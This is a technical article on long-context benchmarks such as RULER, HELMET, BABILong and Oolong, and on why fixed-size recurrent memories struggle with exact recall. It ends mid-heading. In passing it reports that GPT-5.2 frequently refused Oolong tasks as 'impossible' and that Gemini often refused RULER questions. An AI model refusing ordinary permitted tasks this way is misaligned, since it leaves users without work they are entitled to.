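
$$\text{wAvg}_{\text{inc}}=\frac{1}{21}\sum_{i=1}^{6} i\,s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{wAvg}_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{21}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(7-i)\,s_i.$$

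LWM scores higher than Mistral with the increasing weights (69.9 to 55.6) but lower with the decreasing weights (75.7 to 81.2), so which model is better at long context depends on the lengths that matter to the user.

Both averages include lengths beyond what some models can process. A model with a 32K window may score zero at 64K and 128K, which together account for 52% of the total weight when weights increase with length. A low weighted average may therefore reflect the size of a model's window more than how well the model performs within it.

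### What went wrong in 2024

All 17 models in the main comparison are advertised as handling at least 32K tokens, but only ten stayed above the threshold at that length. The plain needle test showed little of the difference between models. On single 2, its standard version, which places the needle in essays, 16 of the 17 models scored 93 or higher at 32K. DBRX, an open model from Databricks, scored 93.2 on that task but only 63.1 on average.

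Hsieh and colleagues analyzed the errors of Yi-34B, a transformer with a claimed length of 200K. It was nearly perfect with words and numbers as needles, but on very long inputs it sometimes returned only part of an identifier. More distractors steadily lowered its score. With a text made entirely of needles, it lost about 40 points at 256K and often returned a value near the right one, as if it had found the right region of the text but not the exact key. Because 256K exceeds Yi's claimed length, part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar length.

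Yi also lost about 15 points when it had eight needle queries to answer instead of one. When one key had several values, it often repeated a value and left out others. In variable tracking, adding hops or chains lowered its score, and it sometimes returned nothing or named variables from the wrong chain. It also tended to copy the worked example at the start of some prompts.

On the question-answering tasks, Yi's score fell towards its score with no text as the number of irrelevant paragraphs grew. Some of its answers were unrelated to the question, and others matched the ones it gave from memory. A model that answers from memory can still get a respectable score on long inputs, because some of those answers are correct. Mistral made a related mistake in common-word extraction, where it sometimes answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but not in the list.

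These models are transformers whose caches held every token of the input within the window, so their failures can't come from a state that was too small. A recurrent model's RULER score could drop for the same reasons as Yi's, so the drop alone doesn't show that the recurrent model's state is too small.

### The first test of RWKV and Mamba

Hsieh and colleagues also ran RULER on two recurrent models, Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-v5, with Llama 2 7B as the baseline. Both scored far below Llama 2 on inputs up to 4K, and their scores dropped significantly when the input grew to 8K. Llama 2 is not a useful baseline beyond 4K, because it also does badly on inputs longer than its training length.

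We would expect this result if fixed-size states lose information, but the experiment cannot separate that explanation from several others, including model size. Mamba-2.8B has 2.8 billion parameters, and Llama 2 7B has about 7 billion. Size affects RULER scores even when the architecture stays the same. Hsieh and colleagues compared three Yi models with the same training data and training length, and the 34-billion-parameter model did much better than the 6-billion-parameter one, scoring higher at 4K and losing less as the input grew.

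The models also differed in training length. Mamba-2.8B was trained on inputs of up to 2K tokens, so even the shortest inputs in the main results, at 4K, were twice that length. Llama 2 was trained on 4K inputs. The models' training text also differed.

RWKV-v5 is a better match for Llama 2 because it has 7 billion parameters and a training length of 4K, so the gap between their scores is harder to attribute to size or training length. But its training data differed too, and data can affect how well a model follows RULER's instructions or continues its unfinished answers. Instruction training can also matter. The chat version of Llama 2 scored 6 points higher than the base version at 4K, and both recurrent models were base models. Only a comparison of models trained on the same data, such as the one by Waleffe and colleagues, can remove most of these differences.

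### Limitations the designers acknowledge

RULER reports one number per length and does not control where in the input the important information lies. Hsieh and colleagues note that this can hide a model's tendency to miss facts in the middle. Position may matter more for a recurrent model, because a fact near the beginning must be retained through more state updates than one near the end. An average over positions can't show whether a model forgets early facts or makes errors everywhere.

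The RULER paper also does not show that its tasks predict performance on real ones. Variable tracking is meant to stand in for following references, and word counting for summarising, but the researchers had no easily scored realistic tasks to check this against. The paper recommends using RULER as a convenient check of a model's behaviour and favouring realistic tests where they exist.

Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that were easy at 4K and left out harder versions on which models did much worse, so a score of 96 at that length does not mean that a model has mastered short inputs. They also tested only a few prompt formats and did not vary settings such as the length of variable names or the size of the made-up vocabulary. Changing any of these could change a model's score, and the effect could differ between models.

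### Scores at 128K and at a million tokens

In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model in the main comparison to score above the threshold at 128K tokens. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reports that the AI company AI21 could not reproduce this result a few months later because Gemini often refused or failed to answer. Several open models have since passed the threshold at that length. LLM Reference lists scores of 96.8 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a hybrid model from 2026, and 94.7 for MiniMax-Text-01.

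A score of 96.8 is probably close to the practical maximum, because even strong models lose about a quarter of the points on question answering. *Merlin* (2026), a study of software that removes repeated text from prompts, ran three RULER tasks on commercial models with 50 examples each. Gemini scored 100 at both 8K and 16K on multi-key 3, the needle task made entirely of identifiers. But on HotpotQA, Claude scored 76 at 8K and 74 at 16K, and GPT-5.1 scored 76 at 8K. In 2024, GPT-4 averaged 78.0 over the two question-answering tasks at 8K. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B peaked at 79.4 on these tasks, even with three attempts per question.

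These scores have hardly moved since 2024, although models have improved a great deal. Some questions are ambiguous or have reference answers that a correct reply does not repeat word for word, which is a likelier explanation than weak reading. A model that scores 77 on the two question-answering tasks and 100 on the other eleven has an average of (11 × 100 + 2 × 77) / 13 = 96.5. Near this level, a difference of a point or so is weak evidence that one model uses long inputs better than another.

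RULER scores at a million tokens still leave some room for improvement. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a larger hybrid, lists 94.7 for that model and 94.2, 90.1 and 87.7 for three other open models. Base models score much lower at this length. Nemotron 3 Super's base version fell from 88.3 at 128K tokens to 71.0 at a million, and Nemotron 3 Ultra's fell from 92.5 to 76.8.

The finished version of Nemotron 3 Ultra thus scored 18 points higher at a million tokens than a base model with the same architecture. The whole gap must come from the later training, possibly along with differences in how NVIDIA ran the two tests. An 18-point gap between two released models with different architectures could have the same causes.

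Training can also target the benchmark, deliberately or not. RULER's program can generate new questions, so memorising answers doesn't help, but the program can also generate unlimited practice examples. NVIDIA used no RULER-style data when it extended Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model to long inputs, but it did consider RULER scores when deciding how to mix the data. Later training included other synthetic tasks, such as scanning a long text in order and looking things up in generated tables.

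Many models score far below the maximum. Among the base models in NVIDIA's comparison, Mistral Large 3 scored 90.1 at 64K but 55.8 at 128K. GLM-4.5 scored 16.1 and 0.0 at the same lengths, probably because the inputs were longer than its base version could handle. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model adapted to Indian languages, whose RULER score fell from 96.6 at 8K to 82.4 at 32K and 46.9 at 128K. Its 8K score equals GPT-4's score at 4K in the original comparison.

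## Do synthetic scores predict question answering on real documents?

Synthetic scores only roughly predict how well a model answers questions about real documents. A model that can't find a sentence in a generated text will probably do badly on real documents too, but a model that finds it every time may still do badly on them. Several teams have ranked the same models on both kinds of test, and the agreement between the rankings ranges from nearly perfect to almost none.

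### Length, topic and memory in natural tests

In tests built from real documents, long inputs usually differ from short ones in more than length. Suppose a model scores 60 on questions about ten-page reports and 40 on questions about hundred-page contracts. The extra length could explain the drop, but so could the legal language or harder questions. *SynthDocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read page images, notes that length, layout, charts and question difficulty vary together in real documents. It uses wholly generated documents to change one of these factors at a time.

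Models may also answer questions about real documents from memorised facts. A partial remedy is to change those facts and keep the rest of the text. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes altering public documents in this way so that a model can no longer answer from memory. For example, if a company report gives 2011 as the year of a merger, one could change it to 2014 throughout and ask for the year. The paper uses this method to make training data, but it would also work for a test.

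*LongBench Pro* (2026) uses unaltered English and Chinese documents and classifies its questions by input length, difficulty and how much of the document they require. Testers can compare long and short inputs using questions of similar difficulty, although topic and style still vary.

### HELMET and rank correlation

HELMET, a suite from 2024, is the best-known attempt to check synthetic scores against applied ones. It has seven categories of task, with inputs of up to 128K tokens:

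- synthetic recall, which includes some of RULER's needle tasks
- questions about long documents
- summarisation
- questions to answer from a set of retrieved passages
- sorting passages by relevance
- writing answers with citations
- learning to classify from many worked examples in the prompt

The benchmark uses model graders for long answers because measures of word overlap are noisy. It also includes worked examples in the prompts so that base models can be evaluated. These examples matter when comparing architectures, since experimental recurrent models often have no instruction-trained version.

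They ran 59 models and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on two tests and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means both tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For example, if two rankings of 11 models differ only in that five separate pairs of neighbours are swapped, the correlation is 0.95.

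HELMET's simple needle tests did not reliably predict results on its applied tasks. Synthetic tasks with more distracting text predicted them better. Questions about retrieved passages were a better guide to the other applied tasks, and HELMET recommends them for quick checks during development. The categories correlated weakly with one another, so no single synthetic score could predict all of them well. For example, a model's rank in summarisation is a poor guide to its rank in citing sources.

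Later papers sometimes state this result more strongly. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (Rossi, 2026) cites HELMET for the claim that synthetic tests are "not predictive of downstream performance". This slightly overstates the finding, because the harder synthetic tasks were somewhat predictive.

Simple tests predict badly partly because most models now pass them. *CoPE* (2026), a study of how transformers encode the positions of tokens, compared several methods at lengths from 8K to 64K. All were nearly perfect on RULER's single-needle and multi-key tasks, yet they differed significantly on real tasks. A test can also fail to separate models when they all score low. On a number-finding task from another suite, every method scored about 35% at all lengths from 8K to 256K. When all the scores are nearly the same, the ranking is mostly noise, even if the test measures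 an important skill.

### A check with the opposite result

The answer can be very different for a needle test that few models pass. In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built synthetic tests by inserting unique strings into unrelated documents and attaching a small question to each string. The model has to find the right strings, answer their questions and sometimes combine the answers. Scores on the basic version ranged from 5% to 74%.

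The team correlated each test with the average of three benchmarks built on real documents: LooGLE, Loong and LongBench v2.

| What the synthetic test adds to finding the strings | Correlation with the real-document average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 |
| Similar strings, or contradictory information | 0.94 |
| Calculation with the answers | 0.94 |
| Clues spread over several documents | 0.91 |
| Logical conditions on which documents contain which strings | 0.77 |

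These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 11 models. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for 0.95 runs from about 0.8 to 0.99, and the one for 0.77 from about 0.3 to 0.94. Even so, the models clearly ranked in much the same order on the basic test as on the real documents.

But the published scores cover only Qwen models and models built on Qwen, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger and better-trained ones tend to be better at most things, so a test of short arithmetic problems might also have correlated with the real-document scores. Xiao and colleagues did not include a short test of general ability, which would have shown how much of the 0.95 correlation is specific to long inputs.

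The sample also contains no recurrent models. Among transformers, more training tends to improve retrieval and general reading skill together. Replacing attention with a fixed-size state could weaken retrieval without affecting reading skill, and then a correlation measured on transformers would give wrong predictions for recurrent models.

The same team also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 of their synthetic examples, and its average over six long-context benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 54.0. This is better evidence than a correlation that the synthetic tasks have something in common with the benchmarks. However, some of the gain may come from general practice at reasoning, and two of the six benchmarks are themselves largely synthetic.

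### LongBench and LongBench v2

LongBench, the suite that includes 200 QASPER questions, has 21 datasets in English and Chinese. They cover questions about one or several documents, summarisation, learning from examples, code completion and a few synthetic tasks. Most come from older datasets, which makes the suite broad, but models may have memorised some of the material. The inputs are also short by current standards, and *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) puts their upper limit at about 40,000 tokens.

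LongBench v2 replaced these tasks with 503 new multiple-choice questions on inputs of up to 2 million words. Each question has four options, so scoring needs neither word overlap nor a model grader, but a model can get 25% by guessing.

In tests by Xiao and colleagues on inputs of up to 128K tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.4 on LongBench v2 and five open models scored between 43.7 and 52.9. The team also ran RULER's HotpotQA task, a synthetic test with human-written questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the open models on LongBench v2 but lowest on the RULER task, with 43.0. DeepSeek-R1-distill-32B, a much smaller model, scored highest of the open models on the RULER task, with 57.2, but second lowest on LongBench v2. A synthetic test can therefore rank models differently from a natural one even when people wrote its questions.

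Rossi's results show an even larger gap, but it is weak evidence about how well the models read. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on a RULER multi-key task at 32K tokens, but only between 16 and 41 on 215 questions from LongBench v2. Two of them scored 16 and 19, well below the 25 expected from guessing, and chance alone rarely produces scores that low on 215 questions. Some replies probably didn't name a valid option, and only the best-scoring model, Qwen3.6, had a prompt that began the answer for it. The software also cut out the middle of each document to fit it into 32K tokens, which may have removed some of the answers.

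Rossi's comparisons within a single model are more useful. Block-sparse attention saves computation by attending only to selected blocks of the key-value cache, which here total about 2,000 tokens. Rossi tested several ways of choosing the blocks on the same trained models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model chooses blocks | Qwen2.5-14B, needles | Qwen2.5-14B, LongBench v2 | Qwen3.6, needles | Qwen3.6, LongBench v2 |
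|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all of them | 100 | 19 | 100 | 41 |
| By the average key in each block | 51 | 19 | 94 | 41 |
| The same, with more blocks when the choice is close | 63 | 19 | 98 | 39 |
| By the range of keys in each block (Quest) | 93 | 21 | 85 | 27 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, choosing blocks by their average key halved the needle score and left the LongBench v2 score unchanged. The model was already doing no better than chance on LongBench v2, so this result doesn't show that needle scores are irrelevant. Qwen3.6, a hybrid with ordinary attention in 10 of its 40 layers, scored well above chance. On that model, Quest lowered the needle score the most and was the only method that clearly lowered the LongBench v2 score. The needle test was therefore a useful warning in this kind of comparison, where the weights stay the same and only access to earlier tokens changes.

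### Making generated tasks more realistic

In RULER, a model can find the needle by matching words. *NoLiMa* removes this shortcut with needles that share almost no words with the question. For instance, the text might mention that a woman lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which character has been to France. This is closer to QASPER, whose questions were written by people who had not seen the passage with the answer. The test is also less controlled, because the model needs outside knowledge to make the connection, and a failure could mean it lacks that knowledge.

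BABILong makes the reasoning harder instead. Kuratov and colleagues took bAbI, an older set of 20 simple reasoning tasks, and scattered its sentences through books. For example, a book might contain the sentence "Mary traveled to the office", and the model has to answer "Where is Mary?" Other tasks require two or three facts in the right order. To find the milk, a model may have to combine the fact that Mary picked it up with the fact that she later walked to the hallway, and a search for "milk" finds only the first.

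Even without the books, the models' median accuracy on these tasks fell from 99% with one relevant fact to 64% with two and 38% with three. Low scores on the harder tasks are therefore partly due to weak reasoning, and only the further drop as text is added can be due to length. With one relevant fact, most models stayed above 85% accuracy only up to about 4K tokens, while GPT-4 did so up to 16K and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64K.

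Some small recurrent models did far better. The recurrent memory transformer processes a text in segments, here of 512 tokens. It uses ordinary attention within each segment and passes a small set of memory vectors, here 16, to the next. Although it is called a transformer, it is recurrent in the sense used here because all its information about earlier segments must fit into those vectors. Kuratov and colleagues fine-tuned a version with 137 million parameters separately on each task, using 10,000 examples per task and inputs of up to 16K tokens. It lost little accuracy up to 128K tokens and still worked at 11 million. A variant with an added associative memory reached 50 million. A fine-tuned Mamba model with 130 million parameters had the best results overall but was too slow to test properly beyond 128K.

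This comparison is weak evidence about architecture, because the recurrent models were trained on thousands of examples of each task, while most of the general models were given only a few examples in the prompt. The team also fine-tuned two transformers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B. But Mistral is about 50 times the size of the recurrent models and was pretrained differently, so it isn't a matched control. A matched control would be an ordinary transformer of about 137 million parameters, trained on the same examples at the same lengths.

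Like RULER's single-needle tasks, these tasks require little memory from a model that can recognize the relevant text. The bAbI sentences are short and formulaic, so they stand out from the prose of a book. The simplest task has at most ten of them, and the answer depends only on Mary's latest location. The result at 50 million tokens is impressive evidence that a recurrent model can filter out irrelevant text over a very long input, but it doesn't show that the model can hold a large amount of information.

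### Adding up a whole document

The questions in most of these tests depend on a few sentences, but people also ask models to find trends in thousands of reviews or to sum up a long conversation. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa et al., 2025) tests this kind of task with a synthetic half and a real half, so its results are especially useful for comparing synthetic and real scores.

The synthetic half fills the input with short texts from existing classification datasets, such as text messages that may or may not be spam. Each text has a date and a user number but no label, so the model has to classify the texts itself to answer questions such as which label is most common, or whether a label became more common after a certain date. A numerical answer that is off by $e$ earns $0.75^e$ of the points, so an error of two earns 56%.

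The real half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. The questions are about totals and patterns, such as the number of dice rolls in an episode, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. The show is popular enough that models might have memorised these statistics, so the team gave three models the episode numbers without the transcripts. The best run got 6 of 100 questions right.

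The table shows scores at similar lengths.

| Model | Synthetic, 128K | Real, about 118K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.4 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.5 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.1 | 32.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9 | 27.4 |

Across the 15 models with scores in both columns, the rank correlation is 0.65. Much of the disagreement comes from models that didn't give an answer. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small Qwen model, which scored zero, often reasoned about the synthetic texts until they ran out of output tokens. GPT-5.2 frequently refused, calling the task impossible or intractable. Without these four models, the correlation rises to 0.85. Excluding models after seeing their scores inflates the correlation, but Bertsch and colleagues identified the failures independently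 by reading the output.

This finding may also explain why Xiao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between Oolong's synthetic half and their real-document average. Their sample included several reasoning models, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If those ran out of tokens on Oolong but not on the real documents, the two rankings would correlate weakly even if each model used the text equally well in both.

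Counting was harder for the models than classifying. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct labels into the input, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Oolong puts the question at the end, so a recurrent model would have to keep a separate tally for every label, user or period that might come up. A single count could in principle be easy to store, since the model would have just one number to update.

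### The defence of synthetic tests

Defenders of synthetic tests can accept most of this evidence, because they can value a needle test without claiming that its score predicts anything. A model that can't find a fact can't use it, so a needle test can reveal a fault with little effort before anyone runs a harder test. Developers already use it this way. According to Kuratov and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 in six stages of increasing length, and moved to the next only once the model passed a needle test and still did well on short inputs.

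On this view, a perfect score rules out only one possible cause of failure. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) supports this view with experiments that put filler between a piece of evidence and a question about it. Five models did substantially worse on the long versions of mathematics, question-answering and coding problems, even when they could repeat all the evidence word for word.

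The defence is weaker for failures, because failing a synthetic test rules out success on a real task only if the real task needs the same skill, and often it doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on Oolong's synthetic half, yet it beat o4-mini on the real transcripts. RULER's hardest needle task requires a model to copy a random string of 32 digits, while a research paper may state its main result in the abstract, a table and the conclusion. If a recurrent model fails to copy the string, that shows a limit on exact recall, but testing whether it would also miss the paper's result requires giving it the paper.

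A needle test is therefore most informative when the models are nearly identical except in how they access earlier text, as in Rossi's experiment. Even a controlled comparison needs to include more than one test on real documents, because models can rank differently on questions from the same dataset in different suites, as they did on HotpotQA in NVIDIA's comparison.

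## Why do fixed-size memories struggle with exact recall?

A recurrent model writes new information over old in the same block of numbers, so what it retrieves can be a mixture of several things it has read. A fixed-size state can also hold only a limited amount of information, but models fail long before they reach that limit. Recent experiments suggest that ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused.

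### How stored values interfere

Linear attention is the easiest case to work through. Its state is the matrix $S$, which it updates and reads as follows:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

A query equal to an earlier key should return the value stored with that key. Suppose a head stores $v_1$ under the key (1, 0) and $v_2$ under (0, 1). The query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so it returns exactly $v_1$. Now the head stores $v_3$ under (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys. The same query gives

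$$S_3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=1\cdot v_1+0\cdot v_2+0.6\cdot v_3$$

If the three values are 5, 2 and 10, the model gets 11 instead of 5.

No other third key would have avoided interference. Keys don't interfere with each other only if they are at right angles, and a plane has at most two such directions. With keys of $d$ numbers, there are at most $d$. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) concluded that a linear-attention head makes retrieval errors once it stores more than $d$ associations. A head with keys of 128 numbers can therefore store at most 128 associations without such errors, and every token of a document adds another association.

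Softmax attention can suppress the effect of the overlap between the same keys. If the model makes its query vector ten times as long, the three scores become 10, 0 and 6 (leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt d$), and the softmax gives the first value 98% of the weight. Linear attention would return the same mixture as before, ten times as large.

Some interference is harmless, because the model only has to pick the right token from its vocabulary. Two random keys of 128 numbers typically have a dot product of about 0.09, positive or negative, so each unrelated association adds little interference, and many of these contributions partly cancel. With $n$ unrelated associations, the total interference is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the size of a typical value. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) mentions analyses that measure capacity by a winner-take-all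 rule, which only requires the right value to score higher than the others. Under this rule, a head can hold more than $d$ associations.

### What decay gates and the delta rule change

Mamba-2's fading, also called a decay gate, adds a factor $\alpha_t$ to the update:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top$$

This makes room for new associations by fading all the old ones equally. Because $\alpha_t$ depends on the current token, the model can learn to fade them a lot when the topic changes and hardly at all elsewhere. A distant needle survives only if the fading is very slow. For a value to keep half its strength over 4,000 tokens, $\alpha_t$ has to average about 0.9998.

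The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention, corrects the memory instead of just adding to it. The model first looks up what the matrix currently returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. A write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the difference it writes:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

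If a text first pairs a key with 5 and later with 7, plain linear attention returns the sum, 12, for that key, while the delta rule with $\beta_t=1$ returns the later value, 7.

DeltaNet is a linear-attention model with the delta rule. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a decay gate to it and called the result Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$$

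Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The table shows what the three-key example returns under each rule, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ at the third write.

| Update rule | Query equal to the first key | Query equal to the third key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | $v_1+0.6v_3$ | $v_3+0.6v_1+0.8v_2$ |
| Decay gate | $0.5v_1+0.6v_3$ | $v_3+0.3v_1+0.4v_2$ |
| Delta rule | $0.64v_1-0.48v_2+0.6v_3$ | $v_3$ |
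| Gated delta rule | $0.32v_1-0.24v_2+0.6v_3$ | $v_3$ |

The delta rule makes the newest association exact but makes the older ones less accurate. None of the rules recovers $v_1$, because no matrix of this size can hold three arbitrary values under these keys. Better update rules give a model more control over which information is lost.

That choice matters a lot in practice. Yang and colleagues tested models of 1.3 billion parameters on RULER's three single-needle tasks. These are the scores at 4K tokens:

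| Model | Number in repeated filler | Number in essays | Identifier in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 (decay gate) | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet (both) | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

The delta rule handles repeated filler well because the same few keys recur, and each repetition overwrites the last one instead of adding to it. Essays keep introducing new keys, and DeltaNet then has trouble clearing space. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to DeltaNet's update rule. Each update can erase the memory matrix along only one direction, so emptying a head with keys of 128 numbers takes at least 128 updates, while a decay gate can empty it in one.

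### The limit on any fixed-size state

Interference occurs only in memories that work by adding up products, but Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every recurrent model, whatever its update rule, number of parameters or training.

A state of three bits can take eight different values. Suppose a model with such a state reads four coin flips and must then repeat them. There are 16 possible sequences, but the model's output depends only on its state, so it can produce at most eight different answers. It will be right at most half the time. In general, a text of $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $D$ can be any of $D^L$ texts, and a state of $b$ bits allows at most $2^b$ outputs:

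$$P(\text{correct copy})\le\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A text that carries ten bits more than the state can hold will therefore come out right at most once in 1,024 tries.

A similar limit applies to looking things up when the question comes after the text. Jelassi and colleagues found that small recurrent models trained on inputs of up to 30 tokens could still look up answers in longer inputs if the question came first. When the question came at the end, as it does in RULER, the same kinds of model did poorly on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

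Ordinary prose is more predictable than random text, so a model can store it in fewer bits. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by asking pretrained models to copy passages from the web, then the same passages with the words shuffled. Shuffling hurt the transformers, but it hurt Mamba more. Even the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, never copied a shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly.

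### Why the limit is not what stops current models

The state of NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model contains 58.7 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they could in principle encode some 40 million seven-digit numbers. No model will store numbers with perfect efficiency, but even a thousandth of this capacity would be enough for 40,000, and a RULER input of 128K tokens has room for fewer than 10,000 needle sentences. Yet the same model failed to recall phone numbers from lists of little more than 1,000 tokens, so the bottleneck must be in how it writes and reads its state.

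Part of the difficulty is learning exact recall in the first place. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. A 300-letter string carries about 1,400 bits, which would fit into fewer than a hundred 16-bit numbers, yet the best recurrent model needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task.

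### Recall and the size of the state

Early tests of associative recall required only one value per input and used a small vocabulary. Several attention-free models got perfect scores on these tests but were poor at recall in real text. Arora and colleagues therefore introduced multi-query associative recall in *Zoology*. In this test, a model reads a list of key-value pairs and then answers several queries. For example, after reading "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model should answer the queries A, C, F, E and B with 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

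In one experiment, small two-layer models were trained on a recall task with sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with a model width (the number of values representing each token) of 64. RWKV and two other attention-free designs got above 90% only when their width was at least as large as the number of tokens in the sequence. This seems to reflect a memory limit, but two other factors may contribute. These designs mix tokens with filters that are fixed after training, which makes it hard to match a query with a key at an arbitrary distance, and a wider model also has more parameters.

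In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) trained six designs on the same recall task, each with several memory sizes. Within a design, a larger memory almost always gave better recall. But designs with equally large memories did not recall equally well, so recall also depends on how a design uses its memory. With a small memory, Mamba recalled better than the other existing models.

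The paper's own design, Based, combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a window of at most 64 recent tokens. The team trained Based, Mamba and a transformer, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order.

| Model | Perplexity | Facts from web pages (SWDE) | Facts from documents (FDA) | SQuAD | Short common-sense tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
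| Transformer | 7.26 | 42.0 | 73.2 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| Based | 7.43 | 30.8 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 46.7 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 46.8 |

The models score about the same on short tasks but very differently on FDA, which requires finding an answer in a long document. They were trained on the same data, so the gap must come from their architectures or from how well each architecture learns from this amount of text.

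However, a larger state did not reliably raise scores on real documents. In smaller versions of Based, researchers lengthened the keys about twelvefold in three steps, which enlarged the linear-attention state by the same factor. Perplexity on tokens that require recall improved steadily, from 2.18 to 2.00, but FDA accuracy went from 12.8 to 11.7, then 20.9, then 12.9. Because accuracy varied so much, a single training run is weak evidence of how state size affects performance on a real task.

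### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

The clearest evidence that models underuse their state comes from Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained small models directly on multi-query recall to measure how much a linear-attention state can hold. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the state held about one key-value pair for every 32 numbers. Changing the parameter count or head layout made little difference. Each value was one of 4,096 tokens, or 12 bits, so the models stored about 0.4 bits of value per number, far below the 16 bits in the calculation above.

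Even at that low density, a layer can store many associations. A single DeltaNet layer with a state of 131,072 numbers correctly returned 3,442 of 4,096 values from an input of 16,000 tokens. Its eight heads have keys of 128 numbers each, which would allow only 1,024 associations without interference, so the layer recalled most of the values despite considerable interference. If NVIDIA's Mamba-2 could match this ratio of recalled values to state size, each of its 56 layers would hold more than 25,000 pairs.

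Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested language models of about 340 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text with a training length of 4,096 tokens. The models had to copy a passage they had just read, and were given the correct previous tokens at each step. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. On passages of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy fell to about the 50% it reached without seeing the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, the same model reached 99.8% with a state of the same size, so the state had already been large enough for the task.

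This fine-tuning is not a practical remedy because it badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. But it suggests that the model recalled poorly because ordinary training rewards recall very little. Only 1.7% of the tokens in the web text completed a rare word pair from earlier in the same input. A transformer seems to learn recall even from this weak training signal, while linear attention needs a stronger one.

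A gentler treatment repeated some sentences later in the same training input and gave extra weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context. It was used throughout the training of one model, Kimi Delta Attention, which combines the delta rule with a separate decay gate for each entry of the key. The model's average on SWDE and FDA rose from 21.0 to 48.9, close to the ordinary transformer's 52.1, but its perplexity on two standard tests got worse by 1.8 on average.

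The transformer also improved with this treatment, to 65.4, although it received the treatment only in the last fifth of training. Training therefore explains much, but not all, of the original gap. So same-data comparisons measure what each architecture learns from ordinary text, which can be much less than its memory could hold.

Decay gates can waste capacity too. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, DeltaNet got 90.4% right and Kimi Delta Attention, with a state of the same size, got 48.5%. After training, 43.7% of the key entries in Kimi Delta Attention lost half of their content within a single token.

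*ANCHOR* (William, Li and colleagues, 2026) found unused state in a very different model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B converted into a hybrid with short-range attention and a recurrent memory in each of its 32 layers. Switching off memory updates in 26 of the layers left perplexity essentially unchanged, at 10.0 instead of 10.2. Switching them off in the other six raised it to 488. Perplexity can miss a loss of recall, but in a layer-by-layer recall test, too, the recurrent memory mattered almost only in those six layers.

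### Which RULER tasks should suffer most

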